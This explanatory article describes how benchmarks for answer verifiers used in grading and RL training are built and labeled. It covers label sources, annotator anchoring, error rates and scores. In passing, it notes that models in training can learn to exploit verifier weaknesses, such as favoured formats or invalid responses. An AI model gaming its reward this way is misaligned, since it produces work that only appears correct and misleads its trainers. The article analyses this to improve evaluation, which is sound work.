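# How benchmarks for reference-based answer verifiers are built and labeled

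## What a verifier benchmark measures and what its builders must decide

A reference-based answer verifier is a program or language model that reads a question, a trusted answer and another model's response, and decides whether the response is correct. Developers use verifiers to grade models and to train them. To score a model on a mathematics or chemistry test, a verifier may have to mark thousands of free-text responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier's verdict is the reward, so the model being trained shifts toward whatever the verifier accepts.

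*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the usual training loop. The model writes several responses to one question. The verifier compares each response with the reference answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, rescales the result, and makes responses above the mean more likely. Suppose a model writes eight responses and the verifier accepts three. The mean is 3/8, so before rescaling, each accepted response is 5/8 above the mean and each rejected one is 3/8 below it. If one of the five rejected responses was correct, the algorithm makes the model less likely to give that correct response.

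Verifiers make such mistakes, and since 2025 several research groups have built benchmarks to measure how often. A verifier benchmark is a set of responses already labeled right or wrong by a source that the builders trust more than the verifier being tested.

### Three kinds of verifier

A rule-based verifier, such as Hugging Face's open-source library Math-Verify, extracts the final answer from a response and uses fixed rules to test whether it equals the reference. A judge is a general language model prompted for a verdict. A trained verifier is a language model, usually a small one, fine-tuned for this task. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers with 3 to 32 billion parameters in *CompassVerifier*. The system in *AutoVerifier* (2026) is a hybrid that uses code where the comparison logic is deterministic and a prompted model for the remaining cases.

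Verifiers that use very different amounts of computation can be almost equally accurate. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested many verifiers on its own benchmark of science questions, SCI-VerifyBench. The trained verifier xVerify-8B wrote a single token per verdict and got 75.2% right. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general reasoning model about thirty times its size, wrote an average of 4,601 tokens per verdict and got 75.6% right.

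### The task and its items

Each item in a benchmark has four parts: a question *q*, a reference answer *a*, a response *r* and a label *l*, which is "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier receives the question, the reference and the response, and returns a verdict *V(q, a, r)*. Its accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label:

accuracy = (number of items with *V(q, a, r)* = *l*) ÷ (number of items)

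String comparison fails when a correct response doesn't repeat the reference word for word. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with pairs of equivalent answers that look different: "sodium chloride" and "NaCl", 1.6 × 10⁶ and 16 × 10⁵, and two ways of writing the hydrogen oxalate ion, HOOC–COO⁻ and HC₂O₄⁻. A verifier needs some knowledge of chemistry to match the last pair. The same drawing also pairs y = 2x + 1 with x = y/2 − 1, which, by design or by mistake, are not equivalent, since solving the first equation for x gives y/2 − 1/2.

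Builders must also decide whether the verifier has to find the final answer in the response itself. In SCI-VerifyBench, the average reference is 25 tokens long and the average response is 2,980, most of which is intermediate work. Li and colleagues therefore define two versions of the task, one in which the verifier sees only what a function extracts from the response's final answer box, and one in which it reads the whole response. Extraction introduces errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

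Two different benchmarks are called VerifyBench. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented one at the ICLR machine-learning conference; it covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning and has a difficult companion, VerifyBench-Hard. Li and colleagues published the other at the AAAI conference in March 2026; it has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Zheng and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, credit each group with the other's benchmark. Here, "VerifyBench" means the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, and "VerifyBench (AAAI)" means the one by Li and colleagues. VerifierBench, which Liu and colleagues built alongside their CompassVerifier models, is a third benchmark.

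### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on an incorrect response. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports an example in a numeric checker that tolerates a fixed relative error. The checker rejects every answer that is off by one when the reference is below 10,000, but accepts every such answer when the reference is 10,000 or more. A false rejection is a verdict of "incorrect" on a correct response, as when a string-matching checker rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2".

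Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it can hide how often a verifier makes each kind. The table shows two invented verifiers tested on the same 1,000 responses, 400 of which are correct.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted (true positives) | 340 | 390 |
| Correct responses rejected (false rejections) | 60 | 10 |
| Incorrect responses accepted (false acceptances) | 30 | 80 |
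| Incorrect responses rejected (true negatives) | 570 | 520 |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| True-positive rate (recall) | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| True-negative rate | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Precision | 91.9% | 83.0% |
| F1 | 88.3% | 89.7% |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Verifier A accepts 340 of 400, so its false-rejection rate is 15%. The true-negative rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier rejects. A rejects 570 of 600, so its false-acceptance rate is 5%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, or 340 of 370 for A. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, or 680/770 for A.

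Both verifiers get 910 verdicts right. Used in training, A would withhold the reward from 60 good responses, and B would reward 80 bad ones. Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates into one number, 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. Errors multiply the training signal by this number, which is 0.80 for A and 0.84 for B, so verifiers with equal accuracy can give unequal signals. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Errors caused by a response's format or wording break that assumption, and a model can learn to produce the format.

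Real verifiers make one kind of error more often than the other. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi gathered, rule-based checkers on mathematics reach a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93, so almost everything they accept is correct, but they reject a fair number of correct answers. On general-science questions, their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. Judges tend to err by accepting incorrect answers. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematical reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones, though the incorrect ones in that test were synthetic corruptions.

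F1 does not count true negatives, which is a reason to report it alongside accuracy, as Liu and colleagues do for VerifierBench. On the benchmark's mathematics responses, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave direct verdicts with 63.9% accuracy and an F1 of 34.9%. If F1 refers to the "correct" class, as it normally does, these figures imply that out of every 100 responses, GPT-4o rightly accepted about 10, rightly rejected about 54 and got the other 36 wrong. A verifier that makes more than three errors for each correct response it recognizes is hard to use as a source of reward, even though 64% accuracy looks mediocre but usable.

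### Why ranking responses is a different task

Reward-model benchmarks are older than verifier benchmarks and usually measure how often a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. The model typically scores each response without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues distinguish reward models, which rank responses by quality, from verifiers, which decide whether a response is correct.

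The difference between ranking responses and giving absolute verdicts matters in training. In a pairwise test, one response is always better, and a reward model passes by scoring it higher, whether the scores are 0.31 and 0.30 or 0.9 and 0.1. In training, a verifier may see a group of eight responses that are all wrong. It should then give all eight a zero, so that the training algorithm learns nothing from the group. A scorer that is good only at ranking would still place one wrong response above the other seven, and the algorithm would reinforce it. High accuracy on pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted with absolute verdicts.

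The reference answer also lets the verifier judge a response by comparing two answers. Otherwise it has to solve the problem, or at least find the flaw in the response, which gets harder as the responses improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the true-negative rate of a verifier without references fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the responses grew stronger.

A reference answer helps a verifier but makes its verdicts depend on the reference being correct. If the reference is wrong, even a verifier that compares perfectly will reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

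### What the builders decide

The best verifiers now score above 90% on several of these benchmarks. *AutoVerifier* reports an average of 93.05% over four of them. When only about 7% of verdicts disagree with the labels, seemingly minor choices in how a benchmark is built can decide which verifier ranks first. Builders must choose the questions, the models that write the responses, the responses to keep, a standard of equivalence, a scoring rule and a source of labels.

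Benchmark builders must first decide which questions to include. Multiple-choice items were the easiest type for most models in Liu and colleagues' tests, while no general model or earlier trained verifier in their comparison exceeded an F1 of 40% on answers that consist of a sequence of elements. Including more multiple-choice questions therefore raises verifiers' scores, and Zheng and colleagues consider such questions pointless in a verifier benchmark. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with no clear tolerance, so a high score on VerifierBench doesn't show how well a verifier judges them.

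Models differ in how they write responses. VerifierBench collects responses from more than 50 models and SCI-VerifyBench from eight. VerifyBench (AAAI) uses only QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose responses average 4,553 tokens and often backtrack. These responses are demanding to read, but a verifier could do well on the benchmark by handling only that model's style.

Builders can keep a broad sample from a large pool of responses or only those that are difficult for existing verifiers. This choice can strongly affect scores, as a small benchmark in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) shows. Its builders started from 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave opposite verdicts, 100 in each direction, and kept those on which two human annotators agreed. On every remaining item, one verifier is right and the other is wrong, so their accuracies must add up to 100%, however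 good both may be on ordinary responses.

Benchmark builders must decide when a response counts as equivalent to the reference answer. VerifyBench (AAAI) accepts both common and systematic chemical names, and it marks a response incorrect if it derives the right result but states a wrong final answer. Liu and colleagues add a rule that depends on the question. If the task is to simplify an expression, an unsimplified response is wrong even if it is mathematically equal to the reference, so two answers with the same mathematical meaning can need different labels. Where a reference lists several acceptable answers, any one of them is enough.

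Besides choosing between accuracy and F1, a benchmark's builders must decide how to score a verifier that returns no readable verdict. In one setting, Li and colleagues capped the output at 8 tokens and gave zero to models that produced no valid judgment within the cap. Builders must also decide how to label responses that are cut off or endlessly repetitive. VerifierBench gives these a third label, "Invalid", but counts them as "incorrect" in its main results. It also matters whether a judge may reason before it answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 66.6% on VerifierBench when Liu and colleagues asked for a direct verdict, and 82.6% when Zheng and colleagues let it reason first. The two groups used different prompts and may have weighted the domains differently in their averages, but weighting alone cannot explain the gap, because the model's highest score in any domain of the direct test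 was 77.9%.

Builders differ most over where the labels should come from, because every other number depends on them. Yan and colleagues had people label every response in VerifyBench. Liu and colleagues used models' labels where the models agreed and had people label the responses that remained in dispute. Subject experts supplied the labels for VerifyBench (AAAI). Xin's audit uses transformations that preserve an answer's meaning by construction, so any rejection counts as an error and no person has to judge it.

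## People label every response: VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard

Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench because existing reward benchmarks compared responses with each other rather than with a reference answer. They wanted to test a reward system on the kind of responses it would score in training, which are complete answers from real models of very different ability to questions with known answers. They also wanted a person to decide whether each response was correct.

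Human labels cost far more than a model's, but they keep the benchmark from measuring agreement with a model, provided that the people form their own view of each response. If a single model judge supplied the labels, it would score 100% on the benchmark, and every other verifier's score would measure how closely it imitates that judge. Taking a vote among several judges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

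Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, faced the same trade-off when they collected training data for a verifier, and they chose models to label it. They gathered 1.14 million responses, had three models label each one three times, and kept the roughly 64,000 whose nine verdicts were not unanimous. When more than three of the nine verdicts differed from the rest, OpenAI's o3 decided the label by majority vote. Paying people to label 1.14 million responses would be impractical, but VerifyBench contains only 2,000 and VerifyBench-Hard 1,000. Yan and colleagues still used models for every step before people assigned the final labels: writing the responses, classifying the questions and narrowing the pool.

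### From 176,000 responses to 2,000

The questions in VerifyBench come from 41 existing sources that supply reference answers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, sorted them by answer type: numeric value, expression, multiple choice or string. Yan and colleagues drew 2,000 questions of each type, 8,000 in all.

Next, 22 models, some open and some closed, each answered all 8,000 questions once, producing 176,000 responses. Llama-3.3-70B compared each response with the reference and gave it a preliminary label. For each question, the builders kept two responses that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected. At least two annotators labeled each of these, and a more senior meta-annotator settled disagreements.

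In an invented example, the question asks for the roots of x² − 7x + 10 = 0, and the reference is "2 and 5". Llama-3.3-70B accepts 17 of the 22 responses and rejects five, and the builders keep two from each group. The annotators then notice that one of the two rejected responses gives the right roots in the opposite order, so three of the four responses are correct and one is wrong.

In the last step, Yan and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions, 250 for each answer type, and kept one correct and one incorrect response to each question. The invented question qualifies because its four responses include at least one correct and one incorrect response. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on this set. Pairing the responses also prevents a verifier from scoring well by looking only at the question. Without the pairs, if 90% of the responses to easy arithmetic questions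 were correct, a verifier could score 90% on those questions by accepting every response.

The procedure also drops questions that almost every model gets right or almost every model gets wrong, because it needs two accepted and two rejected responses for each question. If Llama-3.3-70B accepts 21 of the 22 responses, for example, there is only one rejected response to use. A question is also dropped if all four of its responses turn out to be correct, which happens when Llama-3.3-70B was right to accept two and wrong to reject the other two. The benchmark therefore excludes some of the questions on which the pre-labels were worst. Yan and colleagues' balanced sample is easy to score and interpret, but it is quite different from the responses in a training run, where one model writes every response and the share of correct ones changes as it learns.

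Llama-3.3-70B was used at nearly every stage. It assigned the answer types, generated some of the responses, supplied the pre-labels and was later one of the judges tested. Human annotators decided every final label, but the model influenced which responses they saw.

### Searching 1.45 million responses for disputes

Most responses are easy to verify. In Feng and colleagues' collection, all nine verdicts agreed on about 94% of the responses, although the models can all be wrong even when they agree. A random sample therefore contains few cases on which good verifiers differ, so Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench-Hard to include a higher proportion of them.

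VerifyBench-Hard started with about 1.45 million responses from 18 open-weight models. If each model answered every question once, that is around 80,000 questions, ten times as many as for VerifyBench. Five models then judged each response: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. The builders kept only responses on which the judges split three to two. This excluded any response on which four judges agreed, even if the fifth was right.

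Yan and colleagues sampled 2,000 of these disputed responses, spread across domains and sources, for people to label. The finished benchmark has 1,000 responses, 291 correct and 709 incorrect, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 70.9%. They attribute the imbalance to the large judges' tendency to accept wrong answers. If judges err mostly in that direction, most disputes will be over wrong answers that some of them accepted.

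The filter also changed the mix of answer types. VerifyBench has 500 responses of each type, while VerifyBench-Hard has 430 multiple-choice responses, 252 numeric ones, 230 strings and 88 expressions. Multiple choice is the easiest type on VerifyBench for the leading judges, yet it makes up 43% of the hard set. One possible reason is that a response can give the option's letter, its text or both. If the letter and text don't match, the judge has to decide which counts as the answer.

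The two sets also differ in which models generated the responses. VerifyBench includes responses from closed models and from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, but VerifyBench-Hard includes none from these models. The closed models and the two DeepSeek models were among the most capable in the pool, and DeepSeek-R1 is known for long responses in which it checks and revises its own work. "Hard" thus refers to disagreement among judges about responses from other, mostly weaker, open models. VerifyBench-Hard therefore doesn't directly measure how well a verifier handles a frontier model's mistakes.

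### The annotators and what they saw

Four annotators, all students or graduates, trained for the task and then did the first round of labeling. Two doctoral-level meta-annotators settled disagreements. With two labels per response, the 2,000 disputed responses alone required at least 4,000 judgments, or about 1,000 per annotator if the four shared the work equally. The argument for using a small general team is that comparing an answer with a reference usually takes less expertise than solving the problem. This argument is weaker when the comparison itself needs specialist knowledge, such as recognizing that two notations represent the same chemical ion.

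The annotation interface showed people the pre-label from Llama-3.3-70B for VerifyBench but hid the models' verdicts for VerifyBench-Hard. Showing a verdict risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An annotator who has read "correct" on the screen may check less carefully for errors.

No one has measured anchoring on VerifyBench, but experiments on other labeling tasks show that it can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by a language model, and others worked without help. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Language models also scored higher when graded against the assisted labels. The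 suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

Tagging themes is a matter of interpretation, and people often disagreed about the tags even without help. Deciding whether "5 and 2" matches "2 and 5" leaves much less room for opinion, so the effect should be weaker in VerifyBench. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment closer to that case, in which people checked whether an AI had read emission tables correctly. When participants had to supply a correction for every reading they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. People with a favorable attitude to AI also missed more errors. An annotator checking a yes-or-no pre-label doesn't have to supply a replacement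 value, which should make disagreeing easier, but a favorable attitude to AI could still lead them to miss errors.

Showing people a model's output can also improve their labels. In a medical imaging experiment, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the measured benefit depended heavily on which labels the researchers used to grade decisions. Participants recorded a decision on each image before and after they saw an AI's output. Judged by the dataset's original labels, seeing the output corrected 184 wrong decisions and made 59 right ones wrong, a ratio of about three to one. When the researchers used an independent standard and only the 27 images it treated as unambiguous, the counts were 61 and 40, a ratio of about 1.5 to one.

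In a verifier benchmark, the kind of labeling error matters as well as the number. Suppose a model pre-labels 2,000 responses and gets 100 wrong (all figures here are invented). Annotators who don't see the pre-labels label 95 of those 100 responses correctly but mislabel 38 of the other 1,900, so 43 labels are wrong. Annotators who see the pre-labels correct only 80 of the 100 errors but mislabel just 8 of the other responses, so 28 labels are wrong. The second set of labels is more accurate, but 20 of its errors repeat the model's mistakes, compared with 5 in the first set. The model's true accuracy is 95%, but it scores about 93% against the first set and about 96% against the second. Any verifier that shares the model's mistakes gets some of the same benefit from the second set.

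Yan and colleagues removed this source of error from the hard set by hiding the verdicts. Hiding them matters most in that set because, for every response, at least two of the five judges are wrong. As a compromise, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project on multilingual text, collects a person's own judgment before revealing the model's. Annotators then get a second opinion, and the builders can see how often it changed a label.

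### No published agreement figure

When two people label the same item, builders can report how often they agreed. Raw agreement flatters a dataset in which one label is common, because two people who both answer "incorrect" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of responses, and each calls half of them correct. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so κ is 0.80. If each calls 29% correct, as in VerifyBench-Hard, chance agreement rises to about 59% and κ falls to 0.76.

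Yan and colleagues don't report raw agreement or kappa for either set, or how many responses went to the meta-annotators. Other researchers can't calculate these figures from the single final label. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 316 responses from VerifyBench-Hard to test judges, describes the data as a question, a response, a reference, some information about the answer's type and source, and one verdict on correctness, with no field for the separate votes.

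An agreement figure would have been most informative for VerifyBench-Hard, where the cases were close and the annotators could not see the models' verdicts. It would be hard to interpret for VerifyBench, because two annotators who see the same pre-label can agree because they both followed it, so agreement may be high even where the pre-label is wrong. A second annotator still guards against slips and fatigue, but only weakly against a wrong pre-label that both annotators saw.

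### Answer types and where judges fail

VerifyBench's four answer types call for different comparisons. A numeric value can be an integer, a decimal, a root or a list of numbers. Expressions include algebraic formulas and equations. A multiple-choice answer picks one or more options from a fixed list. Strings cover names, words and short phrases, some of which must match exactly while others need only mean the same thing. Yan and colleagues divided each type into subtypes to see where accuracy fell below the average.

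Judges did worst on a few subtypes, including complex numbers and answers with multiple values among the numeric answers, and formulas and equations among the expressions. Multiple-choice questions with more than one right option were harder than those with one, and strings that had to match in meaning were harder than strings with a specific form.

Errors on answers with multiple values often come from the order of the values. If the reference is "2 and 5" and the response ends with "x = 5 or x = 2", a judge may compare the two position by position and reject the response. Always ignoring order would fix this case but cause errors in others, since (2, 5) and (5, 2) are different points on a graph. The verifier has to determine from the question whether order matters, and Yan and colleagues attribute many of the judges' errors to misunderstanding what the question requires.

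Judges get formulas and equations wrong for a related reason. A judge that goes by appearance falsely rejects (x − 1)(x + 1) when the reference is x² − 1, because it doesn't multiply out the brackets. It also falsely rejects rearranged equations, such as 2x − y + 1 = 0 for the line y = 2x + 1.

Simplification and rounding, like order, have to be judged against the question, because algebra alone does not settle every case. Under the rule Liu and colleagues adopted for VerifierBench, an unsimplified expression is wrong if the task was to simplify. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of 1 + 3.14, which does not equal 1 + π in an exact calculation but may be an acceptable answer to an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

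Feng and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in their data. They had Qwen3-32B describe the error behind each disputed verdict and used o3 to merge the descriptions into 15 categories. The five largest, led by inaccurate calculation and failures of exact matching, covered more than 85% of the cases. The exact shares are uncertain because models did the sorting, but the result fits the trouble with formulas in VerifyBench. It also explains why Feng and colleagues gave their verifier a Python interpreter for arithmetic.

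### What verifiers scored in 2025

The leading general judges did well on VerifyBench and much worse on VerifyBench-Hard. In the table, the results for the two general judges come from Yan and colleagues, and those for the other verifiers are listed in *AutoVerifier*.

| Verifier | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 66.95 | 76.00 |
| GPT-4o (general judge) | 93.15 | 72.60 |
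| Qwen3-32B (general judge) | 95.80 | 71.80 |
| xVerify-8B (trained verifier) | 91.95 | 83.10 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained verifier) | 92.55 | 87.90 |

Yan and colleagues write that the best score on the hard set is 72.4%, but their results table lists GPT-4o slightly above that and a top score of 87.9%. The figure in the text is either wrong or refers to only some of the verifiers. A verifier that rejects every response would score only slightly below 72.4%, and the verifier that scored 87.9% made fewer than half as many errors as that.

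The verifiers rank differently on the two sets. Qwen3-32B leads CompassVerifier-32B by about three points on VerifyBench but trails it by 16 on VerifyBench-Hard. The comparison is not neutral, because Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the hard set and CompassVerifier-32B was not. Llama-3.3-70B, another of the five, scored only 54.7% on VerifyBench-Hard. Math-Verify is far behind both general judges on VerifyBench but passes them on the hard set, where a tendency to reject is an advantage.

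Scores by answer type show how much the mix of types can matter.

| Accuracy (%) | Numeric | Expression | Multiple choice | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VerifyBench | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, VerifyBench | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o, VerifyBench-Hard | 71.4 | 65.9 | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, VerifyBench-Hard | 69.0 | 81.8 | 68.1 | 77.8 |

On VerifyBench, both judges are most accurate on multiple choice and less accurate on expressions and strings. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen3-32B does best on expressions and worst on multiple choice. GPT-4o scores 0.8 points higher overall, but only because the hard set contains so many multiple-choice responses. If each answer type counted equally, as in VerifyBench, Qwen3-32B would lead by 74.2% to 71.0%. Much of that lead comes from the 88 expressions, of which Qwen3-32B judged 72 correctly and GPT-4o 58. With 1,000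 responses, the sampling error for a score around 72% is nearly three points either way, so the published gap is weak evidence of which judge is better.

The drop of 20 points or more from VerifyBench to VerifyBench-Hard is not a pure measure of difficulty, because the two sets also differ in how responses were selected, which models wrote them, the mix of answer types, the share of correct responses, and whether annotators saw a model's verdict.

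When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answers from the prompts, the judges they tested on VerifyBench scored roughly 5 to 18 points lower.

When Feng and colleagues later tested the same judges on VerifyBench-Hard, GPT-4o scored 84.6%, Qwen3-32B 85.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 77.2%, which is 12 to 23 points above the original figures. On VerifyBench, their scores for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were within three points of the originals. The labels were nominally the same, so the most likely explanation is differences in prompts and test settings, which evidently affect close cases far more than ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues' own verifier, which has 4 billion parameters and can run code, scored 96.6% on VerifyBench and 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard.

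By August 2026 a small general model could nearly match that. In the tests for *AutoVerifier*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 96.30% on VerifyBench and 90.29% on 978 of the hard responses with the benchmark's own prompt. With AutoVerifier's revised prompt and code modules, the scores rose to 96.75% and 92.43%. The modules apply fixed rules to tasks such as matching options, converting units and comparing intervals, and return no verdict when no rule applies. They returned verdicts on 372 (38%) of the 978 hard responses, which had split five large judges, and matched the human label every time.

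## Models settle the easy cases and people label the disputed ones: VerifierBench

Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench from more than 1.3 million responses. Labeling them all by hand, at a minute each, would take one full-time worker about eleven years, and most of that time would go to responses that any decent judge gets right. The team therefore used models to settle the cases they could and sent the rest to people. Annotators labeled about 5,000 responses.

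When the second round of model judging produced a consensus, that verdict became a training label for the CompassVerifier models. People supplied every label in the VerifierBench test set. On their project page, Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark as drawn from about a million model outputs and labeled by human experts, but the expert labeling applies only to the small test set.

### From 1.3 million responses to 2,817

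Liu and colleagues collected responses from 53 models by running them on existing question sets with OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation framework. A typical model contributed about 18,000 responses, but Qwen2.5-7B contributed 49,003 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 669. Some prompts included worked examples. The responses range from bare answers to long chains of reasoning, and some are cut off, repeat themselves or give no answer.

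Three small models, the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, then judged each response correct, incorrect or invalid. They gave their verdicts without reasoning first, which limits the computation needed for a million judgments. For three sets of mathematics problems (MATH, GSM8K and AIME), the rule-based Math-Verify added another verdict. The builders discarded every response on which all these verdicts agreed, because they considered a case that weak judges handle reliably to have little value as a test. The same three Qwen2.5 models had also written about a tenth of the responses, so in some of the discarded cases a model had judged its own work.

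DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged each disputed response under several prompts, reasoning before each verdict. Responses with matching verdicts went into the pool of training data, and the rest stayed in the queue for human labeling. No single prompt worked for every dataset, so the builders added another round with tailored prompts for some of them. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, needed prompts written in Chinese.

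Some of the disagreement at this stage may come from differences between the prompts rather than from difficult responses. Liu and colleagues print three prompts for reasoned verdicts. One allows a 1% tolerance on numerical answers, while the other two require the values to match "when rounded appropriately". Suppose the reference is 6.79 and the response gives 6.74, which is 0.7% lower. DeepSeek-V3 should accept it under the first prompt and may well reject it under the others, even if it reads the response the same way each time.

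Before people saw the remaining responses, a string-matching script removed duplicates, most of which were invalid responses, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged proofs, open-ended questions and incomplete reference answers for removal. Annotators labeled about 5,000 of the rest and flagged more questions of the same kinds. Finally, the builders removed near-duplicates among the incorrect responses.

| Step | Who or what decides | Responses left |
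|---|---|---|
| Collect responses | 53 models write them | 1,325,293 |
| Discard the small judges' consensus cases | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, plus Math-Verify for some mathematics | Not published |
| Move the larger judge's consensus cases to the training pool | DeepSeek-V3 with several prompts | Not published |
| Remove duplicates and unsuitable questions | A script and DeepSeek-V3 | About 5,000 |
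| Label, flag and thin | Annotators, then a similarity filter | 2,817 |

The two missing numbers would show how much of the original pool the benchmark represents. The first is how many responses survived the small judges. Liu and colleagues used 54,420 of DeepSeek-V3's consensus cases as training data, and about 5,000 more responses reached the annotators, so at least 59,000 survived, or 4.5% of the pool. The true figure could be much higher, because the duplicates and unsuitable questions also got that far. The second is how many of the roughly 2,200 responses dropped in the last step, after people had labeled them, were faulty rather than just similar to others.

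One item in the test set shows how the stages work. The question asks for 17 words in alphabetical order, and the response gets 15 of them right but puts "octennial" before "ocean". A small judge giving an instant verdict could easily miss the swap, and if another small judge caught it, the response would go on to DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 had found the swap under every prompt, the response would have become a training example labeled "incorrect". Because the response is in the test set, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts must have differed between prompts, and a person decided the label.

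DeepSeek-V3 had almost as many roles in VerifierBench as Llama-3.3-70B had in VerifyBench. It generated some of the responses, selected which disputed cases went to people, screened out unsuitable questions, sorted the test set by answer type and was later one of the judges tested.

### What the test set contains

The 2,817 responses come from 14 question sets, four of which supply 62% of them. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, supplies 639. KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge, supplies 395. Another 355 come from Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very difficult expert questions, and 345 from OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems in mathematics and physics. Of all the responses, 1,151 answer general reasoning questions, 900 mathematics, 387 knowledge and 379 science.

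VerifierBench includes very few responses from some well-known mathematics sets. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, contributes 14, and the 2024 AIME, a demanding competition, contributes three. The AIME count is low partly because the competition has only 30 problems a year. Its answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so once a verifier finds the final answer, comparing it with the reference is trivial. The selection procedure is based only on how hard a response is to verify, regardless of how hard the question is to solve.

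| Answer type | Responses | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 31.6 |
| Sequence | 468 | 16.6 |
| Numerical | 434 | 15.4 |
| Short text | 354 | 12.6 |
| Formula | 343 | 12.2 |
| Several sub-questions | 281 | 10.0 |
| Yes or no, true or false | 46 | 1.6 |

Sequences and questions with several parts make up more than a quarter of VerifierBench. Both types require the verifier to check many elements, and an error in any one can make the response wrong. VerifyBench has no separate category for either type.

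People labeled 1,092 responses correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid. They used "invalid" for responses that stop mid-sentence, repeat themselves endlessly, turn into garbled text or refuse to answer. They also used it when the question or the reference answer was flawed, for example when the question has three parts but the reference has two answers, so a response labeled invalid may still be good.

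The paper's example of an invalid item is a response to a multiple-choice problem about a falling droplet of molten lead. The response sets up the heat-transfer formula, then breaks off mid-word while working out the droplet's volume, before choosing an option. Labeling it "incorrect" would suggest that the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer, but a limit on output length is the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues want to separate invalid responses from incorrect ones because mixing them misrepresents what the model can do. They also argue that invalid responses are especially open to exploitation in reinforcement learning.

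The evaluation prompt given to the tested judges fits only one of the two meanings of "invalid". It states that the reference answer is always correct and the question valid, tells the judge never to question them, and allows "invalid" only for defects in the response. A judge that follows the prompt therefore can't use that label for an item with a faulty reference, although an annotator could.

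The difference between "incorrect" and "invalid" is also small in some cases. Under the annotation rules, a response that reasons at length and then declares the question unanswerable is incorrect, while one that says it needs more information or internet access is invalid.

VerifierBench excludes proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance because a grader can't mark them right or wrong from the reference alone. A proof can be valid without resembling the reference proof. If a question about a physical quantity sets no tolerance, one grader can reasonably accept an error of 2% and another only 0.5%.

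### How written reasons became error patterns

Annotators gave a reason for each label. Liu and colleagues grouped these reasons into error patterns, each a rule about a situation that judges tend to get wrong. The published list has 11 patterns for responses that should count as correct, 17 for incorrect ones and seven for invalid ones, or 35 in total.

Several patterns concern answers that look different but mean the same. If a question asks how much a quantity fell, "−5" and "5" can both be right. When a model changes its answer partway through a response, the final answer counts, whether the change fixes a mistake or introduces one. Other patterns concern answers that closely resemble the correct one but are wrong. An interval that includes its endpoint doesn't match one that excludes it, and a response that picks the right option letter but then states the content of another option is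 incorrect.

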